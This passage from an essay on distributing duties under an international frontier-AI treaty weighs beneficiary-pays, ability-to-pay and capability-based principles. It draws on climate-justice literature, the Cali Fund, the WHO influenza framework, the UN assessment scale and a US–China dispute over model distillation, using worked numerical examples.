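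The free-riding account also treats ignorance differently from contributor-pays. In another of Gosseries's examples, Roberto finds a bundle of 100-euro notes under the carpet of his new house and spends them on 50 bottles of wine from Alexandra's shop. By the time she learns that the notes are forged, he has drunk ten bottles. Neither could have been expected to know. Gosseries thinks Roberto must return the 40 remaining bottles or pay for them with real money. He should probably also pay for five of the ten he drank, so that they share the bad luck. Roberto would then owe 45 bottles' worth despite doing nothing wrong. Barry and Kirby take a similar view of a village that stores so many fish that the village downstream goes hungry, when neither knew the fish could run out. They think the upstream village should hand some over, and so should its descendants if they inherit the store.

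If this is right, a date for excusable ignorance would not exclude everything A gained before it. Suppose the date is November 2023. The profits A's companies had already spent by then are like the wine Roberto drank. Their data centres, experienced staff and market lead are like the bottles he kept, and most of the value of an early start probably remains. Gosseries might not accept this use of his argument now. According to Duus-Otterstrom, Gosseries's later book treats pre-1990 emissions as morally unimportant for present climate duties.

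The account covers poor states too, but it does not treat many of them as free-riders. A farmer in Malawi who gets crop advice from a chatbot benefits from A's work just as a bank in Frankfurt does. But a state free-rides only if others carry more than their proportionate share of the burden, and many poor countries already carry more than their own. Suppose a country receives 0.1% of the world's gains from AI but faces 0.5% of the expected damage because its hospitals and power grid have weak defences. It bears five times its share, so it is not free-riding. A middle-income country with heavy AI use and good defences might well have to pay.

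Some states will also say that they never asked for the benefits. Robert Nozick imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a loudspeaker system for music and talk, which each resident runs for a day. Nozick thought that someone who had enjoyed listening all year had no duty to give up a day when their turn came. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, reply that this argument protects people who benefit passively, not those who deliberately use a public good to make money. They add that Nozick was asking what others may force a person to do, and that fairness might require a contribution even where force would be wrong. States join treaties by consent, so the worry about force matters less here.

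Drafters could use the same distinction for AI. A government that buys a model for its tax office has chosen the benefit, and so has a bank that builds its customer service on one, but a patient whose medicine is cheaper because a foreign laboratory used AI has not. Charging only for active use would leave out a good part of what each country gains. That part would be hard to measure anyway, whereas sellers keep records of their sales and customers.

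### How much does a beneficiary owe?

Someone may accept that a gain creates a duty and still doubt that a bigger gain creates a bigger duty. Suppose an unsafe model does $100 million of damage in D and its developer has gone bankrupt. A company in C had earned $10 million with the model, and a company in State E had earned $200 million. Under Huseby's cap, the company in C owes at most $10 million. The company in E owes at most $100 million, because there is no more damage to repair. The cap does not determine how they should split the bill. If they split it in proportion to their gains, the company in C would pay about $4.8 million and the company in E about $95.2 million. That seems reasonable, but it requires a rule that is not part of the principle.

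Barry and Kirby accept that there will be gaps like this. If the gains do not cover the harm, other principles may determine who covers the rest, or there may be costs that nobody has a duty to bear. Caney objects that a criterion for dividing responsibility among several principles is hard to find. They reply that values conflict throughout political theory, and that giving up every principle but one sacrifices too much for precision. For the climate, they suggest a partial rule that beneficiaries pay for emissions from before anyone now alive was born and polluters pay for the rest. Under that rule, beneficiaries of AI would pay nothing, because frontier systems are so recent.

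The size of a gain also depends on what we compare it with. Caney counts people as benefiting if they are better off than they would otherwise have been. In climate ethics this leads to the non-identity problem. Without industrialisation, different people would have been born, so nobody alive today is better off because of it. Most people who gain from AI were alive before frontier systems existed, so this problem does not apply to them.

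But the size of a state's gain also depends on what would have happened if it hadn't built AI. Say A is $500 billion better off than it would be in a world without frontier AI. If B would otherwise have built the technology and sold it to A, A might have gained $400 billion anyway, in which case its gain from being first is only $100 billion. A could therefore argue that it should pay less because others would have built the technology, even though that argument failed as an excuse for creating the risk.

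Barry and Kirby think you can also benefit from something if it causes you to be in a good state, whatever would have happened without it. Some white businesses in South Africa argued that they would have done better without apartheid. They may have been right, but they still profited from apartheid, and it seems odd to excuse them from any duty for that reason. If we count A's gain this way, it is the full $500 billion. A country whose call centres had closed because of AI would also count as a beneficiary if its hospitals used the technology, even if it had lost more than it gained. That seems about right for a rich country and far too harsh for a poor one, which suggests that our judgement depends on wealth as well as the gain.

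Richard broadens this criticism by arguing that the usual reasons for benefit-based duties apply equally to affluent people who did not benefit, so those reasons really support a duty to pay according to wealth. The law firm case is a good reply when there is a particular victim, since the men's wealth does not explain why they owe those women. It helps much less with a fund to prevent a future catastrophe, which has no particular victims yet.

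### Latecomers and distillation

B is a beneficiary too, and part of its gain comes from A's research. B's developers could read about the transformer for free, and they could skip ideas that A's companies had tried and abandoned. Suppose A spent $300 billion on frontier AI and has earned $360 billion from it, while B spent $60 billion and has earned $180 billion. If the treaty charges states in proportion to their earnings, A owes twice as much as B. If it charges them in proportion to earnings minus costs, B owes twice as much as A, despite starting later, because B has gained $120 billion and A has gained $60 billion.

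As a free-rider, B would owe that money to the people who bear the risk, not to A, whose companies chose to publish. The case is different if a latecomer took what a pioneer had tried to keep to itself.

The United States made that accusation on 8 September 2026, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of sending millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but said these campaigns had made frontier models much quicker and cheaper to develop. They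 also said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the claims were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. In the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) added that the agencies had published no evidence and that the ministry had accused many American companies in July of distilling Chinese models. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson instead attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

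What China would owe depends on which of these positions is right. If the American agencies are right, the six companies are wrongdoers and owe something to the American developers. The innocent beneficiaries are then the customers who get cheaper models, many of whom are American. ABC News reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is gaining users in the United States, and Chen and Li mention nearly 200 American start-ups that asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. If the Commerce Ministry is right, no one was wronged, but Chinese developers that distilled American models still gained from American work, and China could owe a share of the costs as a free-rider. If the Foreign Ministry is right that China is self-reliant, that gain would be small, and China would be more fully responsible for whatever risk its own models create.

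The American position is also awkward, because the agencies object to companies training models on material without its owners' agreement, and many writers and artists make the same complaint about American developers. The cases differ, since a customer who opens an account accepts terms of use, while a developer that copies a public web page may not have agreed to anything. Still, a government that asked for compensation for distillation but refused it for training data would have to explain why that difference mattered so much. American officials who trace Chinese capabilities to American models also help China argue that the pioneers created part of the risk that latecomers pose. They could answer that the owner of stolen property is not usually responsible for the harm a thief does with it.

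### Should pioneers get credit for what others gained?

A might complain that its companies paid for the research and other people got most of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. Economists call these gains to others spillovers.

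But Nordhaus's 2% is the share of value that innovating companies keep, while a treaty would charge states, which also gain when their residents use AI. Suppose frontier AI creates $1,000 billion of value. State A's companies keep 2%, or $20 billion, and users in A get 30% of the remaining $980 billion. A would gain $314 billion, about 31% of the total. Nordhaus's figure is also an average across many industries over half a century, and a handful of companies with the only frontier models might keep more than 2%.

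Under the beneficiary-pays principle, A needs no separate credit for spillovers. The $686 billion that went to people in other countries is not part of A's gain, so A already pays nothing on it, and deducting it from A's bill would count it twice.

A credit could matter under contributor-pays, where A might ask for the benefits it gave the world to offset the risk it created. Gosseries leaves room for this. His main example assumes that Bangladesh loses more from past American emissions than it gains from American technology and economic growth, so larger gains could presumably have cancelled what the United States owed. But the benefits would have to reach the people who bear the risk, and what banks in C gain from AI does nothing for patients in D. Even when the same people get both, they may not have accepted the exchange, and giving them a benefit they did not ask for does not give A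 the right to put them at risk.

It also seems to matter whether the pioneer meant to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Other doctors adopted forceps only after a Flemish surgeon demonstrated his own version in 1723. Volvo let every carmaker use its 1959 three-point seat belt for free, and the design has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States. A developer that publishes its methods has a claim to credit like Volvo's, but one that loses them to distillation does not, even though others may benefit just as much.

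The case for credit is stronger for safety research, because it is one of the things a funding duty would pay for. If A's companies have already published a good method for testing dangerous models, A has contributed part of its share in kind. But safety research often improves the product too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human feedback, partly as work on safety. OpenAI later used the approach to make ChatGPT more helpful, so its customers have already paid for that research. Giving credit for every project with "safety" in its title would also encourage companies to label more of their work that way.

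A reasonable rule might credit only research that anyone can use, at its actual cost, and only up to some fraction of the funding duty. The credit should not reduce repair duties, since a published testing method does not compensate a hospital for an attack.

### What pioneers took from common knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would say that A's accounts leave out a large debt. Modern AI depends on what they call the global tree of knowledge, which includes the logic of Leibniz and Boole as well as today's schools, public research, power grids and online data. No company or country could have produced all of this alone. They argue that people who draw on a shared practice of discovery should contribute something in return. They also argue that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should benefit from it, including the teachers who train engineers and the miners who extract rare earth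 minerals.

Developers already pay wages and taxes and buy supplies, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments reach contributors widely or fairly. It is less clear how the argument covers everyone, since a fisherman on a remote island may have contributed nothing identifiable to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can separate out individual contributions, so sharing the benefits with everybody is the best practical course. Otherwise, they concede, the argument may need the further premise that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common. Some readers will find that premise harder to accept than the conclusion.

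This is a good answer to a pioneer that wants credit for spillovers, because A received a great deal from others before it gave anything. But it does not show that A owes more than B, which drew on the same shared stock and also on A's research. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish a claim to share in the benefits from a claim to have the risks controlled, so their case supports paying for access, but restraint needs a separate argument.

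A state could settle such a debt in several ways. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues list sharing resources such as computing power and data, giving access to AI systems, and transferring part of the proceeds. They warn that wider access could spread dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to prefer money when a model is risky. Benefit sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread the technology quickly. Nordhaus's estimate gives this some support, but spillovers reach people who use the technology, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a figure of two billion people who still lack internet access.

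Dennis and colleagues also suggest that frontier states could offer benefits only to countries that follow safety rules. That might make a treaty more attractive, but it makes the payment part of a deal. If the benefits already belong to everyone, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, poor countries should not have to promise to follow those rules to receive their share.

### Two rules that charge beneficiaries

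Governments have already written payment rules for other shared inputs, including genetic sequence data, the records of DNA from plants, animals and microbes that companies use to develop medicines, seeds and cosmetics. Like AI training data, these records come from all over the world, many are free to download, and it is often impossible to say how much one record contributed to a product.

In 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that larger companies in sectors that depend on digital genetic sequence data should pay into the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. The indicative rates are 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. Companies count as larger if they exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

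The two rates give the same result when profit is 10% of revenue. An AI company with $20 billion in revenue and $6 billion in profit would owe $60 million at the profit rate and $20 million at the revenue rate. If it made a loss on the same revenue, it would owe nothing at the profit rate but still $20 million at the revenue rate. Several leading AI developers have lost money for years, so a treaty that copied this rule should probably use the revenue rate. At 0.1%, the treaty would need to cover $1 trillion in annual sales to raise $1 billion a year.

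The Cali rule avoids any argument about wrongdoing, because a company pays for using the data even if it obtained every record lawfully. The article on Bot Populi proposes a similar levy on commercial AI services, which would support libraries, open-access publishers, projects like Wikipedia and public AI systems, and would exempt research and the development of open models. A working paper that an Indian government department released in December 2025 also links payment for training data to revenue, but its scheme would pay only registered copyright holders. The main weakness of the Cali Fund is that companies do not have to pay unless national law makes them.

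The World Health Organization's member states adopted its Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, after a dispute with Indonesia. Indonesia had stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the framework, companies that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories together pay $28 million a year, about half of the network's running costs, which the WHO put at $56.5 million in 2010. Vaccine makers that receive virus samples also sign contracts to help in a pandemic, choosing from a list of commitments such as giving the WHO at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine they produce or reserving at least 10% for it at an affordable price.

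The annual payment deals with the objection about how the size of a gain relates to the size of a duty, because the cost of the network determines the total and companies' sales of flu products help determine how they divide it. A treaty could fund AI incident reporting and model testing in the same way. If that work cost $1 billion a year and beneficiaries covered half, A, which had 31% of the gains in the earlier example, would pay about $157 million. If AI became ten times as profitable and the work cost no more, the total would stay the same. Developers could also make a promise like the vaccine commitments, by reserving part of their computing power for countries under attack from AI-enabled hackers.

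This model would be harder to enforce for AI. The WHO's laboratories can require companies to sign a contract before receiving the virus samples they need. AI developers have already copied most of the public web, so treaty members would have to make payment a condition of something developers still want, such as permission to sell in members' markets.

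## Should the richest and most skilled states carry the most?

Charging states for their gains from AI requires working out what those gains are, whereas the ability-to-pay principle only requires knowing how rich each state is. Governments already have a formula for estimating that, which they use to divide the UN's running costs.

### Why the rich would pay more

Shue's second principle of equity is that when several parties all have to contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Unlike his first principle, which is about cleaning up one's own mess, it applies whether or not anyone caused the problem. The usual reason for it is that the same sum hurts less the more you have. A $100 charge is a tenth of a yearly income of $1,000, but a thousandth of an income of $100,000.

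Charging everyone the same percentage would still be hard on a person with $1,000, because the last tenth of that money probably pays for food. Under Shue's third principle, it is unfair not to guarantee everyone an adequate minimum if the world has enough for everyone to live decently and some people still have far more than others. In *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008), David Miller likewise excuses poor societies from the costs of climate action and asks the rest to make an equal sacrifice.

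A protected minimum makes a large difference to what poorer states owe. Suppose two states have 10 million people each, with average incomes of $50,000 and $3,000, and have to raise $1 billion together. If they pay in proportion to income, the poorer state owes about $57 million. If the first $2,500 of each person's income doesn't count, it owes about $10 million.

In climate ethics, the ability-to-pay principle appeals partly because a contributor-pays rule can hurt the poor. Mittiga notes that six of the ten largest emitters in 2012 were developing states, so a charge on current emissions would fall heavily on people who can least afford it. A charge on frontier training runs would burden poor people much less, because nearly all of these runs take place in the United States and China. Drafters of an AI treaty therefore need ability-to-pay less to protect the poor from a contributor-pays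 rule, and more to cover costs that nobody in particular caused, such as the cost of giving poor countries access to AI.

### What about who caused the problem?

The obvious objection is that a careful rich state would carry the same duties as an equally rich but reckless one. If two families on a street are equally well off and one floods the road, it seems wrong to split the repair bill between them just because both can afford it. Splitting the bill would also give the reckless family less reason to fix its pipes.

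Caney's *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010) gives two answers. First, the ability-to-pay principle should cover only the costs that polluters cannot fairly be charged for, such as those from the emissions of the dead or the very poor. Second, rich people whose wealth came about unjustly should pay more towards those costs than rich people whose wealth did not.

The remainder is smaller with AI because few of those responsible are dead or poor. It would include harm that investigators cannot trace to any developer, harm caused by developers that have gone bankrupt, and perhaps the risk from early research by people who had a good excuse.

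Caney's second answer adds history to the ability-to-pay principle, which was supposed to work without it. Two equally rich states, A and B, owe the same under a plain ability-to-pay rule, but under Caney's version A might owe more if it became rich partly by endangering foreigners. How much more depends on what drafters count. Suppose 5% of A's income and 1% of B's comes from frontier AI, and the treaty counts that part twice. Of a $1 billion bill, A would pay about $510 million and B about $490 million, a difference hardly worth negotiating over. If the treaty instead counted all of A's income at one and a half times its value, A would pay $600 million and B $400 million, but A's farmers and dentists would then be paying extra because of what its AI companies did.

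So this reply answers the objection in principle but changes little in practice, unless AI becomes a far larger part of the economy. The first reply makes more difference, because it keeps the careful family from paying for the flood whenever the reckless family can pay.

### Wealth and technical skill

Reducing the risk from AI takes money, people who can test whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, and people who can protect the model's weights from theft. A state can have the money but lack the people. Kuwait has a sovereign wealth fund of roughly $1 trillion, but it has no frontier developer and no government testing body comparable to the UK AI Security Institute. It could pay for a hundred evaluators but would have to hire most of them abroad.

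India's average income is roughly $3,000 a year, but it has a very large number of software engineers. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite a count by the UN's telecommunications agency that found at least five AI computing hubs in India and none in more than 150 countries. They add that many states cannot test AI for safety at all.

Some useful skills are most common in poor countries. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI recommends that countries test models in their own languages, because the models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them. A rich state with excellent engineers still needs fluent speakers to find out whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will answer it in a Caribbean creole.

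Wealth and skill don't guarantee access to the models. Britain has skilled evaluators, but they mostly test systems built by American companies and depend on those companies for access. The US and Chinese governments could require their developers to admit outside testers, a power Kuwait could not buy with its wealth.

These differences affect which duties each kind of state can reasonably have. Wealth is a good basis for duties to provide funding and to contribute to a pool that compensates victims when the responsible developer cannot. It is not a basis for duties of restraint, because a rich country may have no AI laboratories to restrain. Technical skill could support duties to lend evaluators, publish testing methods and help another country's hospitals during an attack. A government with authority over frontier developers could have a duty to open their models to inspection. States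 with the skill to make AI safer can often build dangerous systems too, but that danger is a separate reason for a duty and would apply even if their engineers could not help other countries.

Skill-based duties are like a doctor's duty to help a sick passenger on a plane. She should help because she can treat the illness, even if she didn't cause it and isn't the richest person on board. That doesn't mean she should also pay for the medicine. If a treaty needs Kenyan linguists to test a model in Swahili, Kenya might have a duty to make them available, and richer members should pay their salaries. Otherwise a poor state would lose by training experts, and some would train fewer. A country with only twenty good security engineers may need all of them at home, so the duty should depend on how many it can spare.

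### How the UN turns income into a share

Every three years the General Assembly adopts a scale of assessments, which fixes the percentage of the UN's regular budget that each member must pay. The UN General Assembly kept the following method for 2025 to 2027:

1. **Average the income.** The UN starts with gross national income, which is everything a country's residents earn in a year, converted into dollars. It averages this over three years and separately over six, carries out the remaining steps on both averages, and takes the midpoint of the two results.
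2. **Subtract some debt.** For countries below the World Bank's high-income line, the UN takes off 12.5% of their foreign debt, as if they were repaying it over eight years.
3. **Reduce the figure for poorer countries.** If a country's remaining income per person is below the world average, the UN reduces its income by 80% of the gap, where the gap is a percentage of the world average. Countries above the average make up the difference.
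4. **Apply the limits.** Every member pays at least 0.001%. None of the least developed countries, a UN category of the poorest states, pays more than 0.01%. No member pays more than 22%.

For example, a country of 50 million people with an average income of $6,400 has a total income of $320 billion. If it has $160 billion of foreign debt, the UN subtracts $20 billion, leaving $300 billion, or $6,000 per person. If the world average is $12,000, the country is 50% below it, and the UN reduces the $300 billion by 80% of that gap, or 40%, to $180 billion. If the world's total income is $100 trillion, the country's share is 0.18%, compared with 0.32% before the reductions.

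The third step is a rough version of the protected minimum. It reduces what poorer countries pay, but sets no line below which a country pays nothing. The reduction shrinks gradually as a country gets richer, so no government faces a sudden large bill for crossing a threshold.

The 22% ceiling on any member's share of the UN's regular budget works against the principle of capacity to pay, because the United States earns about a quarter of the world's income and would pay more without it. The General Assembly lowered the ceiling from 25% to 22% in 2000, after pressure from Washington. In its latest resolution, the Assembly accepts that members could improve the method for setting shares, "bearing in mind the principle of capacity to pay".

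For 2025 to 2027, the US share of the UN regular budget is 22% and China's is 20.004%, up from about 1% in 2000. China's share has closely followed its economic growth, regardless of when that growth happened, so the US, the pioneer in AI, and China, the latecomer, now pay nearly the same. The current shares are based on income from 2017 to 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so almost nothing that countries have earned from the AI boom affects what they pay today.

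### The UN's proposed fund

The UN could use such a scale for the Global Fund for AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0), with unreliable electricity and very little computing power, to "AI developers" (tier 4). Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of tier 0 countries reach tier 1, where a country typically has a national strategy, basic computing in its universities and some pilot projects. Most of the likely recipients are among the 92 states the UN counts as vulnerable. If all 92 shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million.

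The report calls what the fund would provide a "minimum irreducible" AI capacity. This goes further than Shue's minimum, which covers what people need for a decent life. Someone could agree that Chad shouldn't pay for AI safety and still think Chad would do better to spend $33 million on clinics. The UN answers that a country with no AI expertise can't write sensible rules for the technology or take a real part in negotiations about it. That is a fair reason to pay for a few trained officials, but a weaker one to pay for data centres.

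Contributions would be voluntary. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money "based on their capacity to contribute", which is the ability-to-pay principle without a formula for setting each contribution. The report also suggests that large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would need $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one.

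In February 2026 Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion and told a summit in New Delhi that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, as UN News (2026) reported. That is true only of the few companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, but it suggests that companies have much of the ability to pay. In July he promised recommendations for the fund soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The fund was still a proposal in late November, when he spoke at an AI safety summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the summit's appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity, but mentions no pledges to the fund.

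If members instead divided the cost by the UN scale, three of them would owe these amounts:

| State | Share | $1 billion fund | $3 billion fund | Per resident, $3 billion fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $220 million | $660 million | $1.94 |
| China | 20.004% | $200 million | $600 million | $0.43 |
| Saudi Arabia | about 1.2% | $12 million | $36 million | about $1 |

The poorest countries would pay very little. Afghanistan's rate in the United Nations assessment for 2025 is 0.005%, which would be $150,000 of a $3 billion fund. Charging even that much is odd when the fund is meant to help countries like Afghanistan, so drafters could exempt recipients, as the ozone treaty's fund does.

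The figures in the table assume that every UN member takes part, but the United States might not. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that a White House adviser told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A compulsory charge would be hard to reconcile with that position. Other treaties have managed without American money. The United States never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose members divide the cost of its main trust fund by an adjusted version of the UN scale. The adjustment raises Afghanistan's rate from 0.005% to 0.007% in the contribution table that the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) sent to its members.

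The same adjustment would raise the bills for an AI fund. Without the United States, China's share of what remained would be 25.6%, but the ceiling would limit it to 22%, or $660 million. The other members would each pay about a third more than before, and Saudi Arabia's bill would rise to about $48 million. Under a rule based on ability to pay, the states that joined would then pay more because the richest one stayed out.

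### A rich state with little part in early AI

Saudi Arabia is a useful test of the principle because it is rich but contributed little to the research or training runs that produced frontier AI. Under the UN scale of assessments, it pays slightly more than India, which has about forty times as many people.

Saudi Arabia's government could reasonably ask why it should pay $36 million towards a problem that began in California. If the money buys computing power and training for poor countries, the payment is fairly easy to justify, because Saudi Arabia can afford to help and nobody wronged those countries by failing to build them data centres, so no one else is liable. Saudi Arabia has already shown some interest in this kind of help. Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* describes a meeting that the two governments held in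 September 2025 to build on the UN's financing report.

Now suppose that an American company's agent shuts down hospitals in Kenya, and the treaty asks Saudi Arabia for the same $36 million to compensate them. Most people would think the company should pay, or failing that the government that supervised it. Saudi Arabia can afford the sum as easily as before, but now somebody else caused the damage and can afford to repair it. If the company were bankrupt and its government refused to pay, it would be much more reasonable to ask Saudi Arabia, although Saudi Arabia should then be able to claim the money back from that government.

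Caney's distinction between just and unjust wealth is harder to apply to AI. Saudi Arabia became rich by selling oil, which has done great damage to the climate. It should pay the higher rate under an AI treaty if every kind of injustice counts, but the lower rate if only injustice connected with AI does. The second reading seems better, since a climate treaty could charge for the oil and a state shouldn't pay twice for the same wrong. But two equally rich states would then owe different amounts towards teaching programmers in Chad, because one had earned its money from AI and the other from oil.

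The Gulf states also show that the UN scale is an incomplete measure of ability to pay, because it is based on income rather than total resources. The interest and dividends on Kuwait's trillion-dollar fund count towards its income, but the fund itself does not. Kuwait's share is only about 0.2%, so it would owe about $6 million of a $3 billion AI fund. Applying the ability-to-pay principle fully would mean counting savings as well, and governments with large sovereign funds would probably resist that more than they would resist the principle.

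## Should duties follow only what a state can build now and soon?

If a treaty on frontier AI exists to prevent harm, there is a case for basing duties on capability alone, regardless of wealth or history. Only states whose developers can build dangerous systems, or soon will be able to, can prevent harm at its source. Kuwait could pay for much AI safety work, but it could not stop an accident in another country's laboratory. An airline founded in 1930 and one founded last year follow the same safety rules when they fly the same plane. By the same reasoning, States A and B should have identical duties, because A's ten years of leadership do not make its current systems any more dangerous than B's.

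The research A has published and the models it has released still add to the danger, but A can't take them back. Charging A for them would raise money to protect hospitals, but B's money would protect hospitals just as well. Someone who cares only about prevention should therefore look at what each state can still change.

### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave this way of thinking a moral basis in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), which is about who is responsible for sweatshops, where people typically work 10 to 16 hours a day making clothes for foreign brands. The factory owner says that competitors will undercut him if he raises wages. Exporters press him to keep prices low, and the big brands press the exporters.

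What Young calls the liability model holds people responsible for harm they caused by voluntary and informed action. That works for a manager who has workers beaten, but not for the clothing trade as a whole, because nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to a particular shopper. Young therefore proposes a "social connection model", in which everyone who takes part in a process that produces injustice shares responsibility for changing it. People with more power to influence the process have more responsibility.

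The race to build frontier AI looks similar. Each developer says that its rivals would overtake it if it slowed down, and nobody can say how much of today's danger comes from one laboratory's work in 2019. When a harmful process is still going on and its causes are this hard to separate, Young sees no point in making contributors pay in proportion to what they did. Blame also makes people defensive, so A and B could argue for years about who started the race while both continued to race.

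But Young's account doesn't support capability as the only basis. Young keeps the liability model for traceable wrongs, so A would still answer for those. A state can also have power to influence the race without being able to build frontier systems. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have heavy duties on Young's account but none under a capability-based rule, unless their own developers reached the frontier.

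*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises the objection that the model plays down real guilt, such as the guilt of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the Iraq war. A could use the model to play down its own guilt by describing its ten years without a safety law as a structural problem that everyone shares.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply?

Economists and lawyers have a rule that reaches a similar conclusion without any claim about moral responsibility. When either of two parties could have prevented an accident, the law should hold liable the one who could have done so at lower cost, called the "least-cost avoider". Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, trace the idea to a 1972 article by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff.

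Suppose a company in country B rents a data centre in country A to train a model, and there is a 1% chance each year that the work causes $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. A's government could prevent it for $20 million by checking what the data centre's customers are doing, and B's government could prevent it for $60 million by supervising the company. If both act, they spend $80 million, and $60 million of that is wasted. The duty should go to A because it can prevent the damage more cheaply, not because it led the field. If B could prevent it for $10 million, the duty would go to B.

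Most frontier development isn't like this, because A has no means of supervising a laboratory inside B. Each state alone can then prevent accidents at its own laboratories, so the least-cost rule and a capability-based duty lead to the same result.

The rule is harder to accept if the treaty's members want fewer frontier programmes. Suppose A and B each have a programme, and the world would be much safer with only one. Closing A's would cost A $50 billion a year, because so many of its businesses depend on it, while closing B's would cost B $15 billion. The cheapest solution is for B to close its programme, and A avoids the duty because its head start made its own programme so valuable. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider* gives a similar example, in which a factory's pollution reaches a nearby household. If moving is the cheapest solution, the household should move, even though it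 wasn't bothering anyone. The article accepts that some people would find this outrageous.

A partial answer is that the party that takes a precaution doesn't have to pay for it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa discuss a rule that lets a party recover the cost of its precautions, since both parties benefit from them. A could pay B $20 billion a year to close its programme, and both would be better off than if A had closed its own. But any price between $15 billion and $50 billion a year would achieve that, and B would argue for a high one, partly by citing A's history.

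*Governing AI Agents* (2025) adapts the idea to the companies and people who design, run and use AI agents. It suggests dividing liability by each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. The second criterion brings back ability to pay, so even this practical test involves more than capability.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also found that leaving a court to identify the cheapest avoider after an accident leads both parties to take too little care. Before the accident, they often don't know whose precautions are cheaper, and anyone who takes care also protects the other party from liability. A regulator can avoid this problem by fining anyone who breaks a safety rule, whether or not an accident follows. Unlike two drivers about to collide, governments can talk to each other, but they may not reveal what slowing their AI programmes would cost. A treaty should therefore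 specify each state's duties in advance rather than leave a tribunal to identify the cheapest avoider after a disaster.

### Would claims about the past sink the treaty?

The best-known case for keeping history out of a treaty is *Climate Change Justice* (2010), by the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach. They wanted a climate treaty and wanted rich countries to do much more for poor ones, but they argued that the best and possibly only way to get an effective treaty was to leave out both redistribution and historical wrongs.

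Part of their case is moral. Sunstein and Posner argued in an earlier paper, *Climate Change Justice* (2007), that treating nations as moral agents makes many people who did nothing wrong compensate many people who were never victims. In *Climate Justice* (2012), a review of Posner and Weisbach's book, Farber replies that this is a good reason not to punish a whole nation but a weaker reason not to ask it for compensation. After the first Gulf War, a UN body made Iraq pay for environmental damage, although few Iraqis had any say in the invasion of Kuwait. Farber adds that Posner and Weisbach themselves treat nations as moral agents when they call it unethical for a nation to free-ride on a climate treaty.

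Cass Sunstein, who helped to develop the book's arguments, has since moved away from them. In the essay *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice* (2025), Sunstein accepts that claims based on past emissions and on wealth have problems, but calls the claims "more right than wrong". According to *Of Climate Justice and Magical Realism*, a review of the book that contains the essay, Sunstein still finds it hard to hold people responsible for what their ancestors emitted. That worry hardly applies to a technology as recent as frontier AI.

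The practical part of the case is stronger. Sunstein still warns that insisting on right and wrong might derail agreements that would help vulnerable countries most. This risk would be especially high for an AI treaty, because so few states have frontier developers. If one of those states refused to join, much of the danger would remain outside the treaty.

How much this matters depends on the size of the claim. Suppose A expects a treaty to make it $100 billion better off. It would still gain by joining if the treaty charged it $10 billion for its past, but not if the charge were $120 billion. Farber similarly reads Posner and Weisbach's objections as reasons to reduce compensation, not to abolish it. A's politicians might refuse even a small charge if paying it looked like an admission of guilt. But B has to sign too, and Farber points out that refusing to take developing countries' ethical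 claims seriously could also derail the talks.

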